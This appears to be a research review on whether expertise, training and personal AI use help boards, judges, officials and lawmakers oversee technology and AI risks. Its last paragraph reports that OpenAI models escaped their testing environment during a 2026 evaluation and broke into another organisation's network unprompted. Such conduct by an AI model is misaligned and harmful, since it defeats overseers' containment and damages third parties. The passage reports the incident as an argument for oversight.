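If expert oversight works, companies that have it should suffer fewer data breaches, but researchers usually see only the breaches that a company has noticed and disclosed. One company might suffer ten breaches but notice and report only five, while another with better leadership suffers six and reports them all. The second company would then appear less safe, even though it suffered fewer breaches.

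Haislip, Lim and Pinsker (2017), in *Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ*, studied 1,500 large American companies from 2005 to 2013. Companies whose chief executive had expertise in information technology (IT), or whose board had a technology committee, reported more breaches. Haislip and colleagues took this as a sign of better detection. Companies whose chief financial officer had IT expertise reported fewer breaches, which they took as a sign of better prevention. Either explanation could be right, but the number of breaches is not a test of whether expertise helps if both higher and lower numbers count in its favour.

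*The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* (2021), by the same researchers, extended the period to 2017 and found that chief executives' IT expertise was associated with fewer reported breaches, the opposite of the earlier result. Detection may have improved at all companies, so that prevention had more effect on the later figures, or the relationship may depend on which companies and years the researchers include.

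*Corporate Cybersecurity Governance*, a manuscript on 3,811 American companies from 2010 to 2021, links directors' IT degrees to fewer reported cases of phishing (tricking people into revealing information), incorrect security settings and unauthorised access, but not to less malicious software or fewer breaches overall. A one-standard-deviation increase in IT graduates' share of board seats corresponded to a reduction in phishing of about 6 percent. The manuscript attributes this pattern to such directors encouraging staff to be careful, which helps more against human error than against sophisticated malicious software.

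That is plausible, but it rests on very few cases. IT graduates held about 0.1 percent of board seats. If a typical board has ten members, about one board in a hundred had an IT graduate, or roughly 220 of the 22,106 yearly observations. Companies reported phishing attacks in only 0.3 percent of all observations. Even if IT graduates made no difference, we would expect fewer than one phishing attack among their companies, so finding none would be unremarkable, regardless of the significance test's result.

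The manuscript also finds that companies tend to add IT graduates to their boards after an attack and then suffer fewer breaches. Some of that decline might have happened anyway, because a company that has just had an unusually bad year often has a better one next. Security staff also tend to get more money and attention after an attack, so a new director may get credit for their work.

Larger companies may benefit more from their leaders' IT expertise. Li, Krause and Withers (2026), in *The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise*, studied the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, from 2009 to 2018. Chief executives with IT experience reduced the likelihood of a breach more in the larger of these companies. So did sharing directors with technology companies, and the two worked better together. Shared directors are an imperfect measure of a board's expertise,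 because they may give it useful contacts even if none of its members has IT expertise.

### Directors' expertise in AI

There is even less research on directors' AI expertise, and the closest evidence comes from work on security. In the *Harvard Business Review* article *Boards Are Falling Short on Cybersecurity*, Proudfoot and Madnick (2026) argue that boards pay too little attention to AI's security risks because they are enthusiastic about its strategic potential. Specialist security committees do not necessarily make up for this. The article cites a study of 239 directors on such committees at 62 companies, of whom one had formal education in cybersecurity, five had training or certificates, and 16 had relevant practical experience.

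Proudfoot and Madnick advise boards to focus on choosing and overseeing strong security executives rather than becoming technical experts. This fits the evidence from banks that independent risk managers matter. But a board with no expertise may struggle to recognise a strong executive, and *Inexpert Supervision* suggests that it may not realise it is struggling. One knowledgeable director, or an outside specialist who does not report to management, could help the board choose the executive and then check what the executive tells it.

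Finding that companies with AI experts on their boards earn more, or adopt AI sooner, would not show that those boards oversee AI risks well. Successful technology companies are likely to have directors who know about AI, so the experts may not be the cause of the higher profits. Even if the experts did raise profits, they might do so by accepting more risk. A researcher who studied American bank boards only up to 2006 would have found that financial expertise was associated with better share returns, but would have missed the losses that followed.

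A better study would measure what boards did about risk, such as whether they delayed an unsafe product, paid for independent tests or made managers fix a known fault. It would also need to count AI failures without relying on companies to report them, perhaps by having outside testers try the same attacks on every company's systems. Researchers would have to decide who counts as an expert, since a director who studied computer science in 1985, one who manages an AI laboratory and one who uses a chatbot every day know very different things. Companies could also choose by lottery which of their current directors receive training, as researchers have done with government officials.

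## Officials and judges who were given technical training

Pakistan's civil service academy has let researchers choose by lottery which recruits to train. No company is known to have done this with its directors. American federal judges provide another good test of the effects of training, because many of them took the same economics course and could not fully control when they took it. In both cases the training seems to have changed people's decisions, but it is harder to establish whether it improved them.

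### Statistics for new officials in Pakistan

Every year about 15,000 people sit an exam for Pakistan's elite civil service, and about 200 get in. In *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021) studied new recruits to this service, whose average age was about 27, though the paper calls them "deputy ministers". The academy that trains them does not normally allow random assignment, but it made an exception in 2020, when the pandemic had moved its teaching online.

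Each recruit asked for one of two books. *Mastering 'Metrics*, by the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, explains how to tell whether a policy caused a result or only coincided with it, and treats the randomised trial as the ideal. *Mindsight* is a self-help book. A lottery then assigned the books. Recruits who had asked for the statistics book had a 60 percent chance of getting it, compared with 15 percent for those who had asked for the self-help book. The statistics group therefore had a larger share of recruits who wanted to study statistics, so Mehmood and colleagues adjusted for each recruit's original request. Both groups wrote two essays on their book, watched a lecture by one of its authors and discussed it in a workshop.

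The statistics group then rated quantitative analysis about 1.5 points higher on a five-point scale than the self-help group, whose average was about 3. Its members also scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher in the academy's own assessments of public policy and research methods. They said they would spend about $5,000 more public money than the self-help group on a randomised trial of deworming schoolchildren, and about a third less on figures that only compared schools with and without deworming. The course did not change what they would pay for a senior official's advice.

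Recruits also had to choose between a deworming campaign and computer labs for the schools of Kuchlak, a small city in Balochistan. The form recommended the labs "given IT is the future", so a recruit who wanted to please the researchers had a reason to pick them. Everyone then read a summary of a trial in which deworming had raised hourly earnings by 13 percent up to 20 years later. Before reading it, recruits had guessed about 5 percent on average. Afterwards, the share of trained recruits choosing deworming rose from 40 to 80 percent, while the self-help group's beliefs hardly moved. Among trained recruits, only those who had guessed less than 13 percent switched, which suggests they were responding to the result rather than just to the word "randomised".

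However, the summary also credited deworming with up to three additional years of schooling. This looks like a garbled account of the original Kenyan trial, which compared children who received two or three extra years of deworming with children who did not. Researchers have argued for years about how well the Kenyan results apply elsewhere. Preferring randomised trials to weaker studies is a skill, but an official who has it can still be misled by a bad summary of a trial.

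A year after the training, trained officials were twice as likely to recommend funding for the policy backed by a randomised trial, and recommended three times as much money for it, according to conference slides by Mehmood, Chen and Naseer (2023) with the same title as the paper. These were real budget requests, made as part of their jobs. The training did not change their recommendations for policies on which they had received no such evidence.

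The trial's weak point is that the researchers registered it late. Registration commits researchers to their main outcomes in advance, so that they cannot later pick the ones that turned out well. *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2022), the public entry, dates from December 2022, two years after the training began, and Mehmood (2022) had already described the funding result in an abstract for a conference that June. The study is also fairly small, with 190 participants, and nobody has yet repeated it on similar officials. The same team has trained 230 tax officers and given them either a randomised or a weaker study showing that reminder letters raise more tax. This would test whether training helps officials tell good evidence from bad, but the analysis was still pending in January 2023.

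The course worked about as well on recruits who had asked for the self-help book as on those who had wanted statistics, and mathematical ability made little difference. Training might therefore help reluctant officials too. But these recruits were young, and their marks affected their first postings. Training might work less well on older ministers, who have no exam to pass and may have defended the policy in public for years.

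### Economics for American federal judges

Federal judges are much more senior and keep their posts for life. In 1976 Henry Manne, a law professor, started an all-expenses-paid, two-week economics course for them at a beachside hotel. It ran until 1998, and by 1990 about 40 percent of federal judges had attended. Much of the money came from corporations and pro-business foundations.

*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) compares judges who took the course in different years. Its main analysis leaves out judges who never took it, because they may have differed from those who did. Suppose two judges on the same court attend, one in 1980 and the other in 1984. If the first judge's votes change after 1980 and the second judge's do not change before 1984, the course is a likely cause, because both judges wanted to take it and both were exposed to the same political events. Courts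 mostly assign cases at random, so the two judges should also hear similar cases. Until the late 1980s, the course had more applicants than places and admitted them in order of application, which made it harder for judges to choose their year. This method can show the course's effects only in the first few years, because the second judge soon takes it as well.

After the training, appeals court judges became about 16 or 17 percentage points more likely to vote against federal agencies that enforce labour and environmental law. In the trial courts, where Ash and colleagues had data on about a million criminal sentences, judges became about 6 percentage points more likely to send convicted defendants to prison.

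The evidence on agencies has two weaknesses. First, judges seem to have been turning against the agencies in the three years before they took the course, so some may have signed up because their views were already changing. This earlier shift disappears in several versions of the analysis, but Ash and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out this explanation. Second, the effect disappears when the analysis weights every case equally, rather than every judge equally in each year. The sentencing result is more robust. It holds under either weighting and shows no visible shift before the course, although a formal test could not rule one out.

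### How a course can pass on its teachers' outlook

After the course, judges' written opinions used more economic language, such as costs, benefits and deterrence, but no more statistical language, and possibly less. Judges seem to have learned a way of looking at cases more than methods for checking evidence, which is roughly the reverse of what the Pakistani recruits learned.

Economics can support longer sentences, because they deter crime, or shorter ones, because prisons are expensive and prisoners cannot do their usual work. The course did not emphasise criminal law, yet judges became harsher, as one might expect if they had absorbed their teachers' general emphasis on deterrence. The increase was smaller for drug crimes, at 4 percentage points compared with 8 for other crimes. Milton Friedman, one of the lecturers, always began with the case for legalising recreational drugs. This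 may explain the difference, but it could also be due to chance.

The organisers invited both liberal and conservative economists but did not give them equally important topics. Paul Samuelson usually talked about personal investing, and Orley Ashenfelter used climate to predict the price of wine. George Priest, who taught on the course, said that "a liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous". A balanced list of lecturers therefore does not guarantee balanced teaching. The organisers also kept in touch with judges after the course and invited them to other events, so the judges' new friends and colleagues may have influenced them as much as the lectures did.

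In the programme's defence, it was open to every federal judge, and the organisers did not recruit particular ones. Judges appointed by Democratic presidents attended in large numbers and praised it. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a liberal member of the Supreme Court, thanked it for "lifting the veil on such mysteries as regression analyses". Ash and colleagues agree that it taught nothing outside mainstream economics. A vote against a regulator may also be correct. If judges had been ignoring the costs of regulation, teaching them to notice those costs would have improved their rulings, whichever party liked the outcome.

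There is a little evidence on the quality of the rulings. An earlier study cited by Ash and colleagues found that parties were less likely to appeal antitrust decisions by judges who had taken the course. But other judges did not cite their opinions more often afterwards. Antitrust was also the subject Manne stressed to donors. He recalled asking eleven large companies for $10,000 each and getting all of it within weeks. It is unclear whether the companies got what they wanted, because Ash and colleagues had only about 100 antitrust cases and found mostly weak effects.

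### Teaching officials and judges about AI

The economists Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, who ran the Pakistani statistics trial, also randomly assigned elite Pakistani officials to workshops on AI in *AI Education as State Capacity* (2024). Those who attended became more willing to adopt AI and directed more money towards digitisation. Members of the public, using an online platform, also rated these officials' efforts more highly, especially in land disputes. Randomly assigning some officials to what the researchers call "AI fairness activism" reduced willingness to adopt AI, funding for digitisation and the public's ratings.

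This is probably the project that Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2021) registered as *Training Policymakers in AI*. They planned to divide 300 officials equally among training on AI's benefits, training on its dangers and no training. If so, the workshops took place in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out.

The direction of the effect depended on what the organisers chose to teach, as critics of the Manne programme would have predicted. Neither result shows that officials' judgement improved, since after a course they could spend more on every digital project without having learned to pick good ones, or spend less on all of them and turn down useful systems. A better test would offer officials a mix of sound and flawed projects and see whether training helped them tell which were which.

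*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a much larger trial that comes closer to measuring judgement. The researchers built JudgeGPT, an AI assistant that draws on Pakistani law, and randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first group got the assistant and training in how to use it, the second got the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course. Before the trial, only about a quarter of the judges said they were familiar with systems like ChatGPT.

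Judges who received the specific training used JudgeGPT four times as much as those who took the general course. They asked it to summarise or improve text more often and asked it fewer open-ended legal questions. This was sensible because a judge can check a summary against the original document, whereas checking an answer to a legal question may take as long as researching it from scratch.

Courts with more of these trained judges also resolved more cases. At a typical level of exposure the increase was about 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 percent, and the rate of appeals fell slightly. These figures come from comparing whole districts, so they are less certain than those on individual judges' use. The trial measured how well judges worked with an AI system, not how well they would decide whether a developer should release one. Training also made the judges think more favourably of AI, and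 it is not clear how much of that opinion the assistant's performance justified.

### Stories and facts for state legislators

In late 2021 Schiff and Schiff, who study AI policy at Purdue University, worked with a non-partisan think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States, randomly varying the message. Some legislators got a story, such as one about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or one about the growing competition between the United States and China. Others got neutral information with a fact sheet, and a control group got basic background on the think tank. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar on AI that December, which was optional, unlike the training for Pakistan's recruits.

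Legislators who received a story were 30 percent more likely than the control group to engage, which meant clicking on the material or registering for or attending the webinar. Expert information did no better than stories. Messages about ethics worked as well as messages about economic competition among legislators of both parties.

Clicking on a link suggests interest, but it does not show that a legislator understood the material or voted differently because of it. In many offices an aide may have clicked instead. Legislators had also heard much less about AI in 2021 than they have now, so a good story might make less difference today. Even so, course organisers have reason to advertise with stories, and legislators have reason to be careful with them. The Williams case shows that facial recognition can lead to a wrongful arrest, but a legislator deciding whether to restrict it also needs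 to know how often this happens.

The legislatures that most needed help were not always the ones that responded. Legislators in states without any AI laws did engage more than those in other states, but well-staffed legislatures engaged much more than those that meet for only about a month a year, where members have fewer other sources of advice.

### AI courses for Congress and federal staff

The best-known American course is probably the Congressional Boot Camp, which Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) runs for congressional staff. The institute also trains federal employees with the General Services Administration, the agency that manages much of the government's purchasing. According to Stanford HAI's *Empowering Policymakers*, Mykel Kochenderfer, a specialist in AI safety, has long taught on both programmes. His involvement suggests that they cover more than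 prompt writing, though it does not show how much time they spend on risk. Some members of Congress have studied AI in far more depth. Representative Don Beyer, for example, enrolled in a machine learning degree.

Kochenderfer argues that government, industry and academia should have the closest possible connections, because new ideas need all three. Close connections make sense for putting research to use, but they are less obviously right for regulators, who may need to refuse something a company wants. Manne's course shows why it matters who pays for regulators' education.

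Donors with an interest in AI policy already pay for some of the expertise in Congress. Politico reported in 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. It also reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, was funding fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Because these donors have very different views of AI, competent and honest fellows from the two programmes could leave their offices worried about different things, just as a workshop in Pakistan could cover only AI's benefits or only its dangers. An office that can host only one fellow could ask someone funded by the other group of donors to comment on the fellow's advice.

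Nobody appears to have published evidence on whether any of these American courses improves oversight. Enrolment figures and participants' satisfaction are not evidence of improvement, since the judges who took Manne's course were very satisfied too. When a course has more applicants than places, its organisers could choose participants by lottery and later give all applicants the same developer's safety report, with several important tests missing. They could then compare how many of the missing tests were noticed by those who took the course and those who didn't get a place.

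## Experiments on whether using AI changes how people see its risks

The Pakistani officials who attended AI workshops shifted their opinions toward what their teachers chose to tell them. Leaders who start using a chatbot on their own don't get this teaching. Researchers can test whether use alone changes people's opinions by randomly choosing who gets to use AI, but they have mostly done this with members of the public.

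### Three tasks with ChatGPT

For *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) asked 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom to complete three written tasks in July 2023. They encouraged 504 participants, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

Participants first improved a harsh, misspelt email about a dispute at work. They then judged how persuasive two texts were, one for and one against a universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone). After that, they answered three questions about a difficult passage from a practice test for American law schools. The survey ended with questions about AI, social policy and politics, and typically took 28 minutes in total.

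Using ChatGPT made people less worried about AI in general and less keen to restrict it, although most still wanted the government to limit some forms of it. Their fears about their own jobs did not clearly change. For each statement, the table shows the share of each group that agreed with it or thought it likely, and the range of effects compatible with the results.

| Statement | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Change in points (95% interval) |
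|---|---|---|---|
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | 38.6% | −10.2 (−16 to −4) |
| The government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6% | 58.3% | −8.3 (−14 to −2) |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | 56.4% | +7.5 (+1 to +14) |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | 70.5% | +8.8 (+3 to +14) |
| Technology will replace my job within five years | 19.1% | 16.4% | −2.7 (−7 to +2) |
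| I will lose my job for lack of technological skill | 9.2% | 9.4% | +0.2 (−3 to +4) |

The ChatGPT group also supported more generous social policy. On a five-point scale, its support for government training schemes was 0.21 points higher than the other group's 4.13. Its support for a job guarantee and for a decent standard of living for the unemployed was also higher, by about 0.14 and 0.13 points, but chance could more easily explain those differences. Its members placed themselves a third of a point further left on a scale from 0 (extremely left-wing) to 10 (extremely right-wing). The abstract of the published article, *Rage against the machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2025), emphasises support for policies that help people adapt, such as training.

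Haslberger and colleagues suggest that participants expected AI to help them personally but worried that it would hurt others. This is plausible, but they developed this explanation outside their registered plan, and had registered the opposite prediction about attitudes, that users would become more negative about AI. Another possible explanation is that in the second task, people who asked ChatGPT to assess arguments about a basic income may have read its opinions on welfare shortly before answering questions about welfare. The shift to the left may also be superficial, because participants described their politics just after endorsing several left-wing policies. Haslberger and colleagues think some people may have wanted to sound consistent.

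Everyone in the experiment already had a ChatGPT account. They came from a group of 5,350 account holders that the polling company YouGov found when it surveyed 34,211 people in the spring of 2023. About two thirds of the participants were men, and nearly four fifths had a degree. Only 30 percent used ChatGPT at least weekly, and 23 percent said they never used it. The results were similar without the frequent users. They apply best to people curious enough to sign up, and a minister who has refused to try a chatbot might react differently. Participants gave their opinions straight after the tasks, so the change may have faded within days.

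### Why a change of opinion may not be a gain in accuracy

Because participants were randomly assigned, using ChatGPT very likely caused the change in opinion. The experiment does not show that the new opinions were more accurate, because nobody knew whether AI threatens humanity and the researchers could only compare the two groups with each other.

The tasks also provided little evidence on that question. Suppose, hypothetically, that a participant believed there was a 49 percent chance that AI would seriously harm humanity, and lowered this to 39 percent after half an hour with ChatGPT. (The survey counted people who agreed with a statement and did not ask for probabilities.) Her odds fell from about 0.96 to 0.64. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, that change is justified only if her experience was about one and a half times as likely if AI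 is harmless as if it is dangerous. But ChatGPT could also be good at tidying up emails if it were an early version of a dangerous technology.

Some participants may have started with an exaggerated idea of what ChatGPT could do. When asked to describe in their own words what mattered most about AI and jobs, users devoted a slightly larger share of their answers to the technology's limitations, a difference of about 1.4 percentage points. It would be reasonable for them to lower an inflated estimate of ChatGPT's abilities, but harder to justify becoming less worried about future systems for the same reason.

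A test of accuracy would need questions with known answers. Researchers could ask both groups how often ChatGPT would get a set of law questions wrong, or which failures its developer had found in testing, and compare their answers with the results. They could also ask how confident people were in each answer and check whether that confidence matched their accuracy.

### From a 2023 chatbot to an AI agent

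The version of ChatGPT that participants used in 2023 responded to requests with text. An AI agent can read a mailbox, write a program and run it while its user is in a meeting, so a mistake can have consequences before anyone notices it. Using an agent could alarm people in ways that editing an email with a chatbot would not. An agent that did a week of tedious work without a mistake could also reassure them more than a chatbot would.

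Some of the findings probably still apply, since people who find a product useful may well think better of the whole technology. The lack of any increase in job fears seems less likely to last, because people feel less threatened by a system when they notice what it cannot do, and newer systems can do more. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) similarly warns, in discussing the experiment, that perceived job risk may rise as AI becomes more powerful and more companies use it.

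The Phoenix Center, an American think tank, reports that workers who use AI heavily see more risk to their own jobs than light users do. It argues that familiarity "brings the matter home". This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment, because AI may be better at the heavy users' kind of work, which could explain both their use and the risk they see. Researchers could get better evidence by following the same people from before they first used an agent until several months afterwards. They would also need to follow similar people who had not started, since a frightening news story could change everyone's opinion at once.

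### American workers and an algorithmic manager

People also encounter AI when it makes decisions about them. A field experiment that began in February 2023 studied such decisions with American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small paid tasks. The researchers first surveyed the workers and offered them further work, which would be either a rating task for $3 or a cataloguing task for $1. Three days later, the workers learned which task they had got and whether an algorithm or a staff member had chosen them for it.

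The researchers had assigned the tasks at random, and both involved classifying eight comments by tone. Some workers read experts' predictions about AI, either mostly favourable or mostly unfavourable, while others read predictions about fashion. Four to seven days later, 1,502 workers answered a final survey that seemed to come from a different employer. It asked whether algorithms should replace officials in decisions such as granting parole, allocating food stamps and locating police patrols.

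Having an algorithm as a manager had no detectable effect on these opinions, whether it gave workers the better task or the worse one. Workers did notice the algorithm, though, since those managed by it were less satisfied and put in less effort, and some complained that an algorithm could not know how they would perform.

Workers who read experts' favourable predictions were 12 percentage points more likely than those who read about fashion to support using AI to decide where to increase enforcement against illegal construction. Those who read unfavourable predictions were 8 points less likely. Favourable predictions increased support even among workers who were sceptical at first. Opinions on using AI for parole and restraining order decisions hardly changed, perhaps because people care more about having a human decide when the decision could ruin someone's life.

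The results of this experiment and the British one are compatible. The British participants controlled ChatGPT and mostly found it useful, whereas an algorithm had judged the American workers. A minister who drafts speeches with a chatbot has more in common with the British participants. The survey questions also differed, and a person can think AI is no threat to humanity but still not want it to decide who gets parole. Timing does not explain the difference, because the workers' opinions had not changed immediately after the task either.

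The effect of the predictions may matter more for oversight, because leaders also depend on what their briefers choose to tell them. The favourable and unfavourable versions of the experts' 2018 predictions moved average opinion in opposite directions, so they cannot both have moved it closer to what the evidence supported.

### Knowledge of AI and automation bias

A leader who relies on AI for advice also needs to notice when that advice is wrong. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; final version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn examined whether people who know more about AI are less likely to replace their own judgment with its advice. In 2022, about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one was friendly or hostile. They usually then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human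 analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

An index measured each person's "AI background". Two quiz questions about AI made up a fifth of the score. Familiarity, meaning how much the person had heard or read about AI, made up two fifths. Experience, meaning programming and the use of applications the person recognised as AI, made up the other two fifths. The quiz was so hard that only 25 people answered both questions correctly.

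People with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with middle scores and 16 percent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. If they are right, a leader who has just become comfortable with AI could be more likely to accept its mistakes than one who has never used it.

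The curve is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Changing an answer is not always automation bias, because a person who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well. Three quarters of the scores were below about 0.31 on an index whose highest score was close to 0.9, so the falling part of the curve depends on relatively few people. Those people may also have differed in other ways, such as being more used to solving puzzles on a screen. More encouragingly, among people who did badly in the practice rounds, those with more AI background made better use of the algorithm's advice, with accuracy rising from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent.

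### Cadets at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the aircraft experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's military academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 experiment who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the 2022 group.

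The cadets also responded to information about testing. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, but in only 4.6 percent when they read that the testing and training were still under way. The public's rates were nearly the same in both cases, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Overseers need to take testing into account, because a system's test record is usually better evidence than how impressive its answers sound.

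Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the difference between the cadets and the public, but they accept that they cannot prove it. The army had selected the cadets, who took part three years later than the public, after ChatGPT had come out. The cadets also identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 percent for the public. Controlling for practice scores and AI background did not remove the difference between the groups. AI background itself made no clear difference, but the researchers tested only for a straight-line relationship and could have missed a curve like the earlier one.

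Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure probably exaggerates people's distrust, because it seems to count cadets who were already right and kept their answer as rejecting the advice. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round included AI advice, so the 236 cadets would have seen such advice about 524 times. The analysis covers 516 rounds, which suggests that it includes rounds where the algorithm agreed with the cadet's first answer.

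Enthusiasm for AI need not make officers careless about it. The cadets were more excited about AI than the public but also more worried about its dangers. Kahn and colleagues cite research by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow in which some military participants similarly trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how the armed forces should use and oversee it.

### Knowing about AI and wanting to use it

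Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, measured AI literacy mainly with multiple-choice tests. One had 25 questions on where companies use AI, how it works, good practice and regulation. For another, the researchers had Claude and ChatGPT write 17 questions, one for each of Long and Magerko's competencies.

People who scored lower were generally more willing to use AI. Among 234 undergraduates, each additional correct answer was associated with being 0.05 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use a chatbot for written assignments, so a student who got 20 answers right would be about a quarter of a point less willing than one who got 15. In a separate study of 401 online workers, lower scorers reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months.

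Tully and colleagues think that AI seems magical to people who do not know how it works, and that this awe makes them want to use it. For tasks that did not seem to need human qualities such as emotion or a sense of humour, people who knew more about AI were instead the keener ones. Careless answers could also explain some of the link between low knowledge and enthusiasm, because someone who clicks at random will score low on the test and may appear moderately enthusiastic. As many as 42 percent of the undergraduates failed an attention check, but the result held when the researchers excluded them.

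In a study of 1,000 people, those with lower AI literacy were keener on AI products, even though they thought AI was less capable and feared its effect on humanity more. A leader's eagerness to use AI therefore does not reliably show how dangerous she thinks it is. The relationship between knowledge and fear also seems to depend on the group, since the West Point cadets knew more about AI than the public and worried about it more.

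People who know less about AI tend to be more enthusiastic about it, but most people expect the opposite. Tully and colleagues asked 36 senior executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, and all of them chose those who knew more about AI. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) asks marketers where they would draw the line between creating excitement about AI and misleading people. A company selling AI to a ministry faces the same temptation to mislead, and a minister who does not know how the product works may be the easiest to impress.

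The same leader could score very differently in these studies. A minister who has drafted speeches with a chatbot for two years would get some credit for experience on Horowitz and Kahn's index, but could still do badly on Tully and colleagues' tests. A minister who had read two good books on AI but never used it might do well on the tests but get little credit for experience on the index. A claim that "AI literacy" makes leaders more careful therefore means little without knowing how the study measured literacy.

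### Overestimating one's own work

Using AI can also make people worse at judging their own performance. In "AI makes you smarter but none the wiser", Fernandes and colleagues found that people who worked with AI overestimated how well they had done. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) describes the problem as a gap between how well users perform and how well they think they perform, with users trusting a single AI answer without checking it.

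*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) offers the explanation that quick, fluent answers remove the sense of difficulty that normally prompts people to check their work, especially if they are new to a subject. For example, a minister who reads only a chatbot's clear summary of a bill may go into a debate unaware that she has missed anything. If she had struggled through the bill itself, she would probably know which clauses she did not understand.

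Asking leaders how well they understand AI might not expose this problem. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students rated their own skill with generative AI and then used a chatbot for a science task. Their ratings predicted neither how well they managed their use of the chatbot nor how well they did on the task. A workshop improved their behaviour more clearly than it changed their ratings. A parliament that surveyed its members' confidence with AI before and after a course could therefore miss a real improvement or record one that had not happened.

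### Evidence from company managers

None of these experiments tested whether using AI changes how ministers, legislators or company directors see its risks. The ChatGPT experiment, the Mechanical Turk experiment and the original aircraft experiment tested only members of the public, and Tully and colleagues relied mainly on students and online participants. The cadets will become officers, but they were still students and were not randomly assigned to learn about AI.

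Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable substitute for leaders on this subject, because leaders do not have decades of experience with AI either. This argument makes sense for identifying aircraft but is less convincing for regulation, where leaders have staff to check an answer, face lobbying from companies, and may have to defend a decision in public years later.

*Managing the Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2025), a survey of managers at Danish companies, comes closer to studying leaders. Managers at companies with extensive AI experience were more likely to oppose regulating AI, but also to express concern about AI. They may have seen problems that they preferred to solve themselves, or wanted to protect an investment. The survey also gave randomly chosen managers information about AI's economic consequences and regulation. This made them somewhat more concerned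 but did not significantly change the policies they supported.

The British participants who used ChatGPT became less concerned about AI and less supportive of limits on it. The experienced Danish companies were more concerned but also opposed regulation. So a minister who says using AI has made her worry about it may still vote against regulating it.

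## American lawmakers who use AI and those who do not

None of the experiments on chatbot use included members of Congress, but reporters have asked dozens of members whether they use AI. More than two dozen members and governors told the news site Axios that they did not use AI or had rarely used it (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*, September 2026).

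Several of the lawmakers who do not use AI hold senior committee posts. Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, answered "Heavens no" when asked whether he used it. James Risch, who chairs the Foreign Relations Committee, does not use AI either. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, did not think he ever had. Rosa DeLauro, his counterpart on the Appropriations Committee, said she needed a "primer on AI". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told an interviewer in late 2025 that he didn't think he had ever used it.

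Others had used AI without meaning to. Governor Andy Beshear of Kentucky and Senator Sheldon Whitehouse mentioned the AI summaries in their Google search results. Senator Tim Kaine knew AI mainly as a tool that summarises his email, often wrongly. Representative Maxine Waters could not remember whether she had used it. Almost anyone with a phone now reads some AI-written text, so it is hard to separate users from non-users.

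### Pallone's heroin comparison

One House Democrat, speaking anonymously, called the situation absurd and said, "Anyone who's overseeing this has to be someone who's a regular user." The best argument for this view is that members can spend years on a bill while developers release new models every few months or weeks, so a briefing on what AI cannot do may be wrong by the time a committee votes. A member who tries current models on hard tasks can see the changes firsthand and can tell when a witness is describing an outdated model.

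Bernie Sanders, one of the Senate's loudest critics of unregulated AI, released a video of himself questioning Claude about privacy and data centres. According to NOTUS's *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI*, he said that people can't understand what they are talking about unless they get a sense of the technology. His opinion carries some weight because he has no wish to promote AI.

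After his interview with Axios, Pallone said through a spokesperson, "You don't need to do drugs like heroin to know they should be regulated." He added that members did not have to spend all day talking to chatbots to know that Congress must rein in a dangerous technology. The best argument for this view is that laws apply to millions of people, and a member's own experience covers only one. A senator who has used a chatbot safely for a year has learned very little about how often chatbots harm lonely teenagers. Kaine made an argument similar to Pallone's, saying he had read a lot about AI and trusted his own judgement more than he trusted AI.

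Lawmakers can learn about some of the gravest risks of AI without using it. According to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office, OpenAI models escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation in July 2026 and broke into another organisation's network, although nobody had told them to. No customer could have discovered this by using ChatGPT. Lawmakers can also read reports about data centres' energy use, job cuts, and crimes committed with AI.

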